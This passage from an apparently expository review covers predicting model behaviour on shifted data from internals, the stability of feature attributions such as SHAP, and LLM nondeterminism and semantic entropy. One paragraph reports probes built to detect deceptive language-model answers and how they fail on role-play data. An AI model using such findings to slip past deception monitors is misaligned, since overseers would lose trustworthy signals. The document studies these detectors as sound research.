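| Depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When the held-out models resembled the others, the training settings alone predicted the rule better than the heads did. Anyone who trains a model knows its settings, so in this case they already have much of the information the heads provide. For an unfamiliar combination of settings, the settings were nearly useless for prediction, but the heads still helped. The heads also helped distinguish models with the same depth and weight decay. In every such group with scores on both sides of 50%, the median score of models without a hierarchical head was no higher than the lower quartile of models with one.

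The attention statistics, which include a head's largest attention weight and the average position it attends to, predicted behaviour at least as well as the hierarchical head, though they make no reference to nesting. A person can understand what the hierarchical head does, but it isn't a more accurate predictor. Its advantage is that its meaning suggests which rule to predict the model will follow, whereas someone using the statistics needs other models with known behaviour on shifted data to learn how the statistics relate to behaviour.

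### Models that turn statements into questions

The second experiment used 79 larger Transformers with about 19 million parameters each. These models turn an English statement into a yes/no question, so "My dog does like the ravens that do dance" becomes "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" A model can get this right by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary, because they are the same word. They differ in "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". Moving the main clause's auxiliary gives the correct "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", while moving the first one gives the ungrammatical "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?"

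Li and colleagues looked for heads that placed more than 0.2 of their attention on the main-clause auxiliary in at least 80% of in-distribution sentences, and 59 of the 79 models had such a head. They report that 76% of those 59 favoured the main-clause rule on shifted sentences, and that 85% of all models that favoured the rule had such a head. Those percentages imply the following counts.

| | Favoured the main-clause rule | Did not |
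|---|---|---|
| Head present | 45 | 14 |
| Head absent | 8 | 12 |

Of the 79 models, 53 (67%) favour the main-clause rule. This share rises only to 76% among models in which the head was found, and falls to 40% among the rest. Li and colleagues call the head a reliable positive signal, but by these counts it is a rather weak one. The head did better in a separate evaluation that grouped the models by their overall pattern of answers, with an AUC of 0.76.

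The data's design may explain the weakness. In every in-distribution sentence, the main-clause auxiliary is also the first auxiliary, so a head that attends to the first auxiliary also passes the check. The bracket test doesn't have this problem, because its in-distribution strings contain violations that a model could ignore.

### Predictive and causally faithful explanations

A predictive explanation correctly forecasts what the model will do on new inputs. Li and colleagues tested the natural assumption that an explanation predicts because it is faithful to what produces the output. They removed the attention patterns by making every head spread its attention equally over all earlier positions, kept the rest of the model unchanged, and measured accuracy on the shifted strings again.

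Models whose heads detected violations on shifted strings then followed the nesting rule less, as expected if those heads help carry it out. But models with sign-matching heads on shifted strings followed it *more*. Sign-matching heads are about as strongly associated with the nesting rule as violation-detecting heads are, yet their attention patterns interfere with it. Removing one head at a time and replacing each pattern with its average both gave the same result, with smaller effects.

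A pattern inside a model can predict that the model follows a rule without causing it to, if both have a common source. Suppose an early layer counts the open brackets. The final classifier can use that count to apply the nesting rule, and a head in a later layer may also use it and add something unhelpful. The head is then evidence that the count exists, but removing the head improves the answers. Li and colleagues conjecture that sign-matching heads are either a side effect of learning the nesting rule or parts that malfunction on shifted data, but they did not establish which.

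The result is less paradoxical than their summary suggests, because they sorted the heads by behaviour on shifted strings, whereas the forecasts used heads sorted by behaviour on in-distribution strings. Removing heads sorted the second way tended to lower accuracy on the shifted strings, whatever the heads' type. Part of the reason may be that a quarter of the heads classed as sign-matching on in-distribution strings switched to favouring violations on shifted strings. So the patterns behind the bracket forecasts may often have supported the rule.

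The question-forming models provide clearer evidence that a model's internals can predict its behaviour without causing it. Li and colleagues removed the same heads that they had used for the forecast, which had weakly predicted the rule. Removing them changed the average probability of the main-clause auxiliary by less than one percentage point across the 59 models, and all the models kept perfect in-distribution accuracy, so the models didn't need these heads to follow the rule.

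Researchers also commonly use this kind of removal, called ablation, to check whether an explanation is faithful, usually on in-distribution data. In the bracket models, ablation lowered in-distribution accuracy by only 0.6% on average but substantially changed accuracy on shifted strings. The correlation between the two effects was just 0.24. Researchers who tested only in-distribution strings would have concluded that the attention patterns hardly mattered. Li and colleagues suggest that the models have backup mechanisms that compensate on familiar data and become unreliable elsewhere.

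A predictive explanation is enough for a developer to decide which of several models to reject. Repairing a model requires a faithful explanation, because changing a part that is correlated with a fault but doesn't cause it may do nothing or make the model worse.

### Trusting the correlation for a single model

When a developer finds a hierarchical head in a bracket-checking Transformer, the 96% figure applies only if the model resembles the 180 that Li and colleagues studied and the nesting rule is about as common among models of its kind. Even a new combination of depth and weight decay lowered the AUC from 0.85 to 0.73. The sign may not exist at all in other architectures. Li and colleagues also trained LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a string one symbol at a time and has no attention heads. All of these LSTMs scored above 60% on the shifted strings.

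*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) argues that research on mechanisms inside language models lacks a coherent theory of when a claim about one model holds for another. Without such a theory, a developer has to establish the correlation again on similar models by measuring how they behave on shifted data. This is practical for networks with 150,000 parameters, but hardly anyone can train dozens of copies of a frontier model to do it.

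The developer may also have little reason to examine the heads. Anyone who thinks to look for violation-tracking has already thought of the nesting rule, and can test the model directly on `())(()`. The forecast would be more useful when nobody can produce the shifted inputs, but then nobody can check that the sign works either. Li and colleagues present their study as a proof of concept and acknowledge that real tasks may have no known set of candidate rules.

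### Predicting individual answers from causal features

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) asked whether they could tell from the internal values of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model with 8 billion parameters, if its answer to an unusual input was right.

The experiments used five tasks and changed details in each that should not affect the answer. The model had to name the person mentioned only once in a sentence, judge whether a price fell within a range, give the country of a city, answer multiple-choice exam questions, or follow an instruction to pretend it knew nothing about Harry Potter. The changes lowered its accuracy by 1 to 27 points.

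Their best method, counterfactual simulation, relies on a known description of how the model solves the task. In the name task, the model reads something like "Anna and Ben were working at the shop. Ben decided to give a book to" and should answer "Anna". Earlier research had found that models do this partly by working out whether the answer is the first or the second name. Huang and colleagues located the internal values that carry this position, using inputs the model answered correctly. They then checked each new answer as follows:

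1. Run the model on the new input. Suppose it mentions Carl and Dora and the model answers "Dora", the second name.
2. Copy the values that carry the position into a run on an input the model handles correctly, such as the one about Anna and Ben.
3. See whether the answer changes from "Anna" to "Ben", which is the second name there.
4. Repeat with other correctly handled inputs. The more often the expected name appears, the more likely the original answer is to be right.

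This check does not require the correct answer for the new input. But if the expected position comes from the model's own answer, as in this example, a model that computes the wrong position and then uses it consistently will pass.

Huang and colleagues compared the method with the probability the model gave to its own output and with probes. A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal values, here to separate right answers from wrong ones. The table gives the AUC for this task in six of the ten shifted settings, using the best version of the output probability and of the simulation.

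| Task and change | Output probability | Probe at the end of the prompt | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price range, new currency symbol | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Names, Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Countries, prompt in another language | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 |
| Countries, unusual example cities | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Exam questions, misleading extra option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
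| Harry Potter, rephrased question | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation was best in eight of the ten settings, though its lead in the last row is smaller than the variation between repeated runs (0.056). Its performance also stayed steady as the shift grew. In the country task, the prompt contains two example cities from a single country. The model was right 89% of the time with examples from Vietnam and 72% with examples from Suriname. Between these two cases, the AUC of the output probability fell from 0.933 to 0.739, while that of the simulation was almost unchanged (0.932 and 0.931).

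The method did worse where researchers knew less about the mechanism. On ordinary exam questions, its AUC was 0.785, compared with 0.810 for the output probability. These questions cover subjects from law to algebra, and Huang and colleagues could describe only the mechanism for choosing among lettered options.

### Where the two studies pull apart

A feature's causal influence on a model's answers is neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting the model's behaviour. Huang and colleagues conclude that only features the model uses to make its predictions can reliably signal its behaviour, but the heads in Li and colleagues' question-forming models are a counterexample, at least for weak signals. In Huang and colleagues' own experiments, a probe on background information scored 0.749 when they rephrased the name task, ahead of the same kind of probe on the causal values (0.665). They also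 found values in early layers that strongly affected the answer but predicted errors poorly, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not it answers correctly.

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from what each study compares. Li and colleagues compare models, so their sign has to mean the same thing across models. They measure it on familiar data, so it doesn't matter much if the head behaves differently after the shift. Huang and colleagues compare different inputs to a single model and measure its internal values on the shifted inputs. A feature that merely accompanied correct answers on familiar inputs may stop doing so after the shift, and it makes sense that the link to correct answers would last longer for features the model uses.

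This also means that Huang and colleagues' method can only monitor a model in use. It can flag a doubtful answer when an unusual input arrives, but developers cannot use it to predict whether the model will withstand conditions that have not occurred yet. Li and colleagues attempt that harder prediction, but have weaker evidence that their method works.

### Attempts on larger models in 2026

Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) turn this question into a competition in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, and cite both studies as close to their aim. Entrants must predict whether a language model that has solved an olympiad mathematics problem will also solve altered versions of it. For each problem, the organisers write a short program that computes the new answer when they change, for example, the sides of a triangle. In trials with an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, a probe predicted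 robustness with up to 58% accuracy and a classifier based on the model's confidence with up to 69%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The competition's deadline is 25 October 2026, according to the Fields Model Initiative's page, so there are no results yet. An entry can win without an explanation, because the rules also allow methods that use only output probabilities or other external measurements. The better of the two baselines relies on confidence.

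*Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) ranks image classifiers by their circuits, the small sets of connections that produce a given prediction. The method extracts a circuit for each class in each of two data sources. A classifier's score is the average similarity between circuits for the same class minus the average similarity between circuits for different classes. Across 48 classifiers trained on PACS images, the score had a rank correlation of 0.88 with accuracy on an image style left out of training, such as sketches. The best of three measures that compare internal values without tracing circuits reached 0.58.

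Banerjee and colleagues say the method uses only weights, but its definition compares circuits across data sources, so it needs inputs from more than one source. Their proof that the ranking becomes correct as the number of sources grows assumes that more accurate models have higher scores. They support this assumption with the observed correlation, which again comes from a particular population of models.

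Probes of language models have had mixed success on changed inputs. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, probed models that forecast events. They predicted which way a forecast would move after a change to the input in 84% of cases, including some where the model's written reasoning did not show the change's influence. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) uses a model's internal values partway through its reasoning to predict what it will do. It proposes using the predictive features to change that behaviour, which would work only if the features also influence it.

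A signal read from a model's internal values can itself be brittle. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) trained five probes to detect deceptive answers. Three reached an AUC of 1.000 on in-distribution data, but the best reached only 0.722 on two shifted datasets combined. Most did well on one of these datasets, where the instructions alone distinguished honest from deceptive cases, as they had in training. None scored above 0.706 on the other, which contained role-playing conversations where the deception was in the answers. The perfect in-distribution scores did not predict this drop. Another team's probe of a larger model, with 70 billion parameters, had reached 0.964 on the role-playing dataset, so size may help.

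## Whether explanations stay the same across runs and inputs

Researchers who forecast a model's behaviour from an explanation need to know whether they would get the same explanation again. The explanation can change if someone retrains the model with a new seed, if another analyst chooses a different explanation method, or if the input differs slightly, for example because of sensor noise. Even rerunning the same method on the same model and input may give different scores, because some methods use random sampling.

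Only retraining changes the model. In the other three cases the model is as robust as before, so a change in the explanation may come from the explanation method rather than the model.

### Comparing two explanations

People usually read a feature attribution as a short list of the most important features, so researchers often compare the lists. Write T<sub>k</sub>(A) for the k highest-ranked features in explanation A. The top-k overlap of two explanations is the share of those features that they have in common:

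$$S_k(A,B)=\frac{|T_k(A)\cap T_k(B)|}{k}$$

The table gives three invented explanations of one loan decision.

| Feature | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Debt | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Savings | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Loan size | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Age | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Years in job | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The top three features in A are income, debt and savings. In B they are income, loan size and age, so their top-3 overlap is 1/3. A and C have the same top three, so their overlap is 1. But A's scores are much closer to B's (a straight-line distance of 0.04) than to C's (0.31). When several features have nearly equal scores, tiny changes can reorder them.

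Overlap also needs a baseline, because even random selections share some features. If two selections each pick k features at random, they share on average a fraction of their picks equal to k divided by the total number of features, which is half when picking three out of six.

### Retrained models

Black and colleagues measured how much input gradients change when only the seed changes, or when the training sets differ by a single example. As a baseline, they compared the gradients of one model on different inputs. The table gives the average top-5 overlap for their five non-image datasets. The baseline comes from the seed experiment.

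| Dataset | One model, different inputs | Same input, new seed | Same input, one training example changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| Seizure detection | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Warfarin dosing | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Taiwanese credit | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Adult income | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.89 |

In seizure detection, two models' explanations of the same recording were no more similar than one model's explanations of two unrelated recordings, although networks of this kind were about 98% accurate. High accuracy on in-distribution data therefore doesn't guarantee that explanations will stay the same after retraining.

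The two-sensor models show why this could matter for robustness. The models with weights (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7) make identical predictions on all the training data, but their explanations, the gradients, differ at every input. Comparing the gradients therefore reveals underspecification that comparing the training predictions would miss. It also shows, without any shifted data, that the models will behave differently once the sensors disagree.

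Agreement between explanations across runs can be a misleading sign of robustness. Black and colleagues prove that two classifiers can have different gradients almost everywhere and still give every input the same label. Conversely, runs that all start from zero weights end with the same gradient, but the model still fails when someone reverses the second sensor.

Black and colleagues made attributions more consistent by averaging them over several models, which on average doubled agreement on their main measures. But averaging can also hide disagreement that would have served as a warning, as with the two sensor models, whose average attribution is (0.5, 0.5).

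Their selective ensembles also preserve part of the warning, because the models vote on each input and the ensemble gives no answer if a statistical test finds the vote too close. If half of all retrained sensor models get the sign wrong after the reversal, the ensemble will give no answer at least 95% of the time. On ordinary test data, no two ensembles of ten models gave different answers to the same input. They gave no answer for 3% to 6% of inputs on six datasets, and for 29% on German Credit, which had only 800 examples.

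Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, separated the random choices that a single seed usually controls. They trained pools of 100 networks, varying only the starting weights, only the order of the data, only the dropout, or all three. From each pool, they kept the models whose test accuracy was within a set tolerance of the pool's best, using tolerances from 0.1 to 3 percentage points. Researchers call a group of models with nearly equal accuracy a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event.

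They then measured how often models in the set disagreed about a label. For pairs of models that agreed, they used top-k overlap to compare attributions from four methods.

On three non-image datasets, varying the data order or the dropout usually produced the largest sets of near-best models. Even so, the models in these sets agreed with each other more, in both predictions and attributions, than those in the smaller sets from varying the starting weights.

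This is less surprising given that they count only models whose accuracy is close to the best one. On a dataset of spoken letters, accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.6 points when the starting weights varied and 0.9 when only the dropout varied (with training batches of 32 examples). If accuracies are more spread out, fewer of them fall close to the best one. The size of the set therefore mostly measures how tightly the accuracies cluster, and is a poor measure of what the models have learned.

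On two image datasets, the source of randomness made less difference to the attributions. Apicella and colleagues suggest that accidental overlap may be more likely on images because the top 10% of a small colour photograph contains about 307 values. But two random selections of 10% of the features overlap by 10% on average, however many features there are, so the number of values cannot explain a higher average overlap.

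Their figure for disagreement about labels, which reaches about 50% on CIFAR-10, is also easy to misread because it counts every image on which any two models in the set disagree. If each of 100 models independently had a 1% chance of departing from the usual label, at least one would do so on 63% of images.

### Reruns of SHAP on one model

SHAP is a feature attribution method based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. SHAP measures how much the model's output changes when a feature is added, and averages this change over every order in which the features could be added. Since the model needs a value for every feature, the software replaces absent features with values from background examples, usually a sample of the training data.

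With the input (1, 1) and the background example (0, 0), the sensor model 0.7x<sub>1</sub> + 0.3x<sub>2</sub> outputs 0 when both features are absent, 0.7 with only x<sub>1</sub> present, 0.3 with only x<sub>2</sub> present and 1 with both. Adding x<sub>1</sub> raises the output by 0.7 whether it is added first or second, so its score is 0.7. Likewise, the score of x<sub>2</sub> is 0.3. With 16 features there are 65,536 combinations to try for each background example, so software often tries only some of them and uses a limited number of background examples.

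Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, tested how much this sampling affects explanations. In one case, they explained the same credit refusal twice with the same trained model, and the two runs shared none of their top three features. One run ranked the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest, while the other ranked savings, the checking account and credit history highest.

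Each explanation was repeated five times with 100 background examples. For a neural network trained on a dataset of 45,000 borrowers, even the most important feature differed in 42.9% of pairs of runs. The most important feature was much more stable on two datasets with fewer than 1,000 examples, where the same feature ranked first in 96% to 97% of runs. High-confidence predictions could also have unstable explanations.

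Almost none of these differences looked large under a measure based on the distance between scores, but the rankings still changed, as they did between explanations A and B in the loan example.

Hwang and colleagues also found that retraining the model generally changed explanations more than rerunning SHAP did on the small datasets, while rerunning SHAP changed them more on the large ones. Someone who retrains a model on a large dataset and finds different SHAP rankings may therefore be seeing mostly sampling noise. To rule this out, they would first have to rerun SHAP on one model and measure how much its rankings vary. That can be slow, since a single SHAP run on 9,000 test cases took Hwang and colleagues about 24 hours on one GPU. Black and colleagues' results don't have this problem because they used plain gradients, which involve no sampling.

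Explanations can also stay similar across runs because the method makes a simpler comparison than the analyst intended. K-means, a clustering algorithm, can summarise the training data as a few typical points, which SHAP can use as its background for comparison. The explanations then vary much less between runs. But when Hwang and colleagues compared them with explanations that used the full training data, the top three features of a decision tree differed by more than a set threshold in 89% of cases, compared with 6% for randomly chosen background examples. They do not call the K-means results wrong, since a different background defines a different comparison. However, an analyst who wants to know how a borrower differs from the actual population would not learn that from the K-means explanations, even though they are stable.

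### Different kinds of model and different methods

The type of model can also affect the explanation. In the single-author preprint *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) trained four tree-based models and one linear model on 24 datasets, then compared their SHAP feature rankings on the inputs that all five labeled the same (about 68% on average). The rank correlation averaged 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and the linear one.

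Another comparison also included neural networks. The last column gives the share of pairs with a correlation below 0.5, the level that Thackshanaramana counts as substantial disagreement.

| Pair of models | Mean rank correlation | Substantial disagreement (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear and linear | 0.827 | 6.7 |
| Tree and tree | 0.717 | 10.0 |
| Neural and neural | 0.552 | 34.4 |
| Linear and tree | 0.525 | 40.1 |
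| Linear and neural | 0.509 | 46.9 |
| Neural and tree | 0.509 | 48.8 |

Two neural networks disagreed almost as often as a linear model and a tree did, so the title's claim that the family "determines" the explanation is too strong, at least for neural networks.

Part of the gap between tree–tree and tree–linear agreement may come from the use of two versions of SHAP. In the main experiment, Thackshanaramana used an exact version for the trees and a sampled version for the linear model. When he used LIME for every model, on five of the datasets, the gap was 0.078, compared with 0.261 for SHAP in the main experiment. He attributes the smaller gap to LIME's local linear approximations, but the gap would also shrink if the two versions of SHAP had caused part of it.

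Models can agree on every label and still have different explanations, because matching labels show only that the models place each real input on the same side of a threshold. SHAP also runs the models on mixtures of real inputs that never occur in the training data, such as (1, 0) for the two sensors. If two models have different exact SHAP values for the same input and background, their outputs must differ on that input or on at least one mixture. Comparing SHAP values is therefore a crude stress test, but nobody chose its inputs to resemble the conditions of use, and a mixture might describe an impossible case, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job.

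Such differences can still help in choosing a model. On data about criminal defendants, the main factor was prior convictions for one tree-based model and age for the linear model, even when both predicted a high risk. If the courts changed how they record convictions, the tree-based model's predictions would probably suffer more.

Disagreement between explanation methods applied to the same model is even weaker evidence about robustness. For example, the loan model from the introduction computes 3 × income − 0.5 × debt. One applicant has an income of 4 and a debt of 30, while the average applicant has an income of 5 and the same debt.

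| Method | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 3 | −0.5 |
| Gradient × input | 12 | −15 |
| SHAP, compared with the average applicant | −3 | 0 |

The gradient ranks income first, while gradient × input ranks debt first. SHAP counts the applicant's income against them because it is below average. All three results are correct for this model, which is as simple as possible, because each method measures something different.

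Explanation methods are harder to check on complex models. In *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education*, Swamy (2025) applied five of them to models of students' performance in online courses. The methods gave systematically different explanations for the same students and models. Expert educators found the explanations useful for deciding what to do but did not agree on which ones to trust.

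### Slightly changed inputs

A common measure of local stability looks for the fastest change in the explanation near an input x. Write E(x) for the explanation of x and r for the largest change allowed. The measure is

$$\max_{0<\|x'-x\|\le r}\ \frac{\|E(x')-E(x)\|}{\|x'-x\|}$$

A low value means that similar inputs have similar explanations. *Robustness in Machine Learning Explanations* (Hancox-Li, 2020) describes experiments in which David Alvarez-Melis and Tommi Jaakkola slightly altered a model's inputs. The model's outputs stayed stable, but the explanations from LIME and SHAP often changed drastically.

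According to Apicella and colleagues, Amirata Ghorbani and colleagues call an explanation fragile if someone can deliberately change an input so that it looks the same to a person and gets the same prediction but has a substantially different explanation. Because the definition requires the prediction to stay the same, a prediction can be robust even if its explanation is fragile.

A prediction can be robust even when an accurate explanation of it is extremely unstable. Suppose a model with one feature computes x + 0.01 sin(1000x) and predicts the class from the sign. The output is always within 0.01 of x, so at x = 0.5 an attacker has to move the input by about 0.5 to change the class. But the gradient, which serves as the explanation, is 1 + 10 cos(1000x), and it can fall from 11 to −9 when x changes by about 0.003.

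The sensor model with weights (−3, 4), by contrast, has the same gradient everywhere, so its explanation is perfectly stable, but an input change of length 0.2 can reduce its output at (1, 1) to zero.

Stability does contribute to robustness when the gradient is also short. Suppose the gradient has length g at x, and its stability measure is at most β within distance r. Then no change of length r or less can alter the sign of the output if

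$$g\,r+\tfrac12\beta r^2<|f(x)|$$

For an output of 1.1 and a gradient of length 0.5, a β of 10 guarantees that the prediction stays the same for input changes of up to about 0.42, while a β of 0.4 extends this to about 1.4. The guarantee requires a proven upper limit on β over the whole region. Testing a few hundred nearby inputs gives only a lower bound on β, because the gradient may change faster between the tested points.

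An explanation method can also be too stable. In *How can we trust opaque systems?*, Schuster and Boge (2025) point out that a method may give similar explanations to any two similar inputs, even if the model classifies them differently. An image and its adversarially perturbed copy would then have the same explanation, which would hide the model's weakness.

### Unusual explanations as a warning

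Explanation shift is a change in the distribution of explanations between in-distribution inputs and new ones. Ben Braiek and Khomh treat it as a possible warning of errors. A developer can look for it without labels by computing attributions for both sets of inputs and testing whether the attributions differ.

This could work better than monitoring the inputs directly, because it should ignore changes in features that the model does not use. The sensor models show both the advantage and its limits. Suppose the training readings average zero, the correct answer is always x<sub>1</sub>, and someone reverses the second sensor, so that (1, 1) becomes (1, −1). For a linear model, a feature's SHAP score is its weight times its signed difference from the average.

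| Weights | SHAP scores at (1, 1) | SHAP scores at (1, −1) | Unlike any in training? | Prediction (correct answer: 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | No | 1 |
| (0.7, 0.3) | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.7, −0.3) | Yes | 0.4 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, −0.5) | Yes | 0 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | No | −1 |

Explanation monitoring correctly raises no alarm for the model that ignores the second sensor and correctly raises one for the two models that combine the sensors. But it misses the worst failure, which is in the model that relies entirely on the reversed sensor, because that model's explanation at (1, −1) is the same as it was in training at (−1, −1). It also misses the green-pixel rule's failure on a cow on a beach, where the explanation is that few pixels are green, as it was for every non-cow in the training data.

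A simpler detector that checks whether the two sensors agree would catch the fault in every case, but it would raise a false alarm for the model with weights (1, 0). Detection also depends on which explanation is monitored. Each model's input gradient is the same before and after the reversal, so monitoring gradients would detect nothing. If the correct answers change while the inputs stay the same, for instance because a new law alters who repays their loans, monitoring explanations or inputs would not reveal the change.

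Unstable explanations on particular inputs might be another warning sign, but the evidence is indirect. Hwang and colleagues found that explanations generally varied more between reruns for low-confidence predictions. On the large borrower dataset, however, they sometimes varied more for high-confidence predictions.

Thackshanaramana proposes a reliability score for each input, calculated as the average correlation between the explanations of several models that agree on its label. When he left out one of five models, its explanation agreed with the others' in 89.2% of high-scoring cases and 34.1% of low-scoring ones. This shows that the score predicts whether another model would have a similar explanation, but not that predictions with high scores are more often correct.

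### Criteria for a robust explanation

Schuster and Boge point out that nobody knows the correct explanation of a complex model, so researchers can't directly measure how accurate an explanation is. They propose two requirements instead.

Each method must first be robust by itself. It has to give similar explanations for similar cases, where a case is an input together with the model's output, and distinct explanations for distinct cases. In symbols, with d and d′ as measures of distance and tolerances chosen for the application, the demand for similarity is

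$$d'(z_i,z_j)<\varepsilon\ \Rightarrow\ d\big(E(z_i),E(z_j)\big)<\delta$$

The demand for distinctness rules out a method that gives the same explanation for everything. Schuster and Boge also apply both demands to whole models. Some methods produced nearly the same maps after Adebayo and colleagues randomised the model's weights, so they fail by that standard, however stable they are.

Explanation methods that pass must then agree about the same case. They must also have the same goal, since explanations of a single prediction and of the whole model can differ without either being wrong. Schuster and Boge allow rare exceptions to the requirement that different cases have different explanations, because two cases can sometimes share one.

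The argument for trusting explanations that agree is that several methods are unlikely to make the same mistake. In Hancox-Li's example, three methods that are each wrong 20% of the time and err independently are all wrong only 0.8% of the time. But LIME and SHAP both run the model on artificially altered inputs, so strange behaviour on those inputs could cause errors in both. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent.

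Requiring similar explanations can also conflict with faithfulness. The gradient of x + 0.01 sin(1000x) correctly describes how the output responds to very small changes, but it fails the requirement because it varies sharply between nearby inputs. A method that smoothed away the oscillation would pass but no longer describe those responses. Schuster and Boge present no experiments. They acknowledge that passing both requirements does not ensure that an explanation is correct, and that researchers have yet to measure how closely passing corresponds to correctness.

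Hancox-Li argues that whether instability is a defect depends on what the explanation is for. If it only has to describe how one model works, analysts should expect different models to have different explanations. Stability matters when the explanation is meant to reveal real patterns in the world, since a feature may look important only because of an arbitrary choice of model. Hancox-Li cites work by Jiayun Dong and Cynthia Rudin on data about repeat offending, where equally accurate models could rely more on race and less on criminal history, or the reverse. An organisation could therefore pick the model whose explanation the public will find most acceptable.

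Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggested that unstable explanations may be good enough for debugging a model. Hancox-Li agrees that they may be good enough for checking that the model's mathematics works as expected, but argues that improving the model requires explanations that capture real patterns.

Judging robustness involves both purposes. To predict how a particular chest X-ray network will fail, a hospital needs to know whether that network relies on the letters in the corner of the image, whether or not a retrained copy would rely on something else. To decide whether the letters will still predict the disease elsewhere, the hospital also needs to know how they relate to the disease in the world.

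Agreement among many models can only partly answer the second question, because they may all have learned a pattern, such as the grass on the farms, that exists in the training data but not where the models are used.

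## Repeated answers and written reasoning in language models

Anyone who uses a large language model can ask it the same question again, and many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Repeated answers are a kind of reproducibility and written reasoning is a kind of explanation, so users can look for both signs even though few of them can retrain the model or inspect its attention heads.

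Repeated answers all come from one trained model, so any shortcut the model has learned is present every time. Comparing them therefore can't reveal underspecification the way comparing retrained models can.

### Why the same prompt gives different answers

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature T, the software replaces each probability p<sub>i</sub> with

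$$\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

If two tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40%, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 69% and 31%. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a post from the AI company Thinking Machines, shows that the same prompt often gives different texts at temperature zero, when it ought to give the same text every time. The company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 gave "New York City".

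A language model can answer the same prompt differently because servers process many users' requests together in a batch, and the fastest way to split up a long sum depends on the size of the batch. The batch size varies with the number of users, which changes the order of the additions and therefore the rounding. If two tokens have almost the same probability, a rounding difference can change which is higher, and every later token builds on that choice. People often blame the GPU's parallel cores, which may finish in an unpredictable order and so add numbers in a different order each time. Thinking Machines found that this is not the cause, because computing a language model's output normally involves no step that depends on which core finishes first.

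When the company switched to routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, these routines raised the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the GPUs also affect the text. The problem is worst in reasoning models, where a rounding difference in an early token can change the reasoning that follows and affect accuracy.

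Making a language model's output repeat exactly has the same limitation as fixing the seed in training, because the user learns nothing new from the repeats.

### Voting and semantic entropy

Variation between answers can be useful because it shows which answers the model gives only some of the time. The simplest way to use it is majority voting, or sampling several answers and keeping the most common one. Voting improves accuracy on questions where the correct answer is the most common and lowers it on the others.

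Suppose a test has 100 yes/no questions. A model answers correctly 60% of the time on the 50 easier ones and 40% of the time on the 50 harder ones, so its average accuracy is 50%. Two separate answers to the same question match 52% of the time. A majority vote over 101 answers is right about 98% of the time on the easier questions and 2% of the time on the harder ones. Voting therefore makes the system far more reproducible, with two such votes matching about 96% of the time, but average accuracy is still 50%.

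Votes are also hard to count when the model answers in sentences, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, group answers by meaning. They put two answers in the same cluster if each implies the other in the context of the question, and use another language model to judge this. If P(c|x) is the probability that an answer to question x falls in cluster c, the semantic entropy is

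$$SE(x)=-\sum_c P(c\mid x)\,\ln P(c\mid x)$$

A user who can't see the model's probabilities can use the share of sampled answers in each cluster instead. Suppose ten answers fall into clusters of 7, 2 and 1. Then

$$SE=-(0.7\ln 0.7+0.2\ln 0.2+0.1\ln 0.1)=0.25+0.32+0.23=0.80$$

| How the ten answers divide | Largest share | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 0 |
| 9, 1 | 90% | 0.33 |
| 5, 5 | 50% | 0.69 |
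| 7, 2, 1 | 70% | 0.80 |
| Ten different answers | 10% | 2.30 |

Entropy and voting can rank questions differently. The 7–2–1 division has a clearer majority than the even split, but its entropy is higher because it contains three distinct answers. Neither measure depends on which cluster is correct, so the entropy would still be 0.80 if the seven matching answers were wrong and the two were right.

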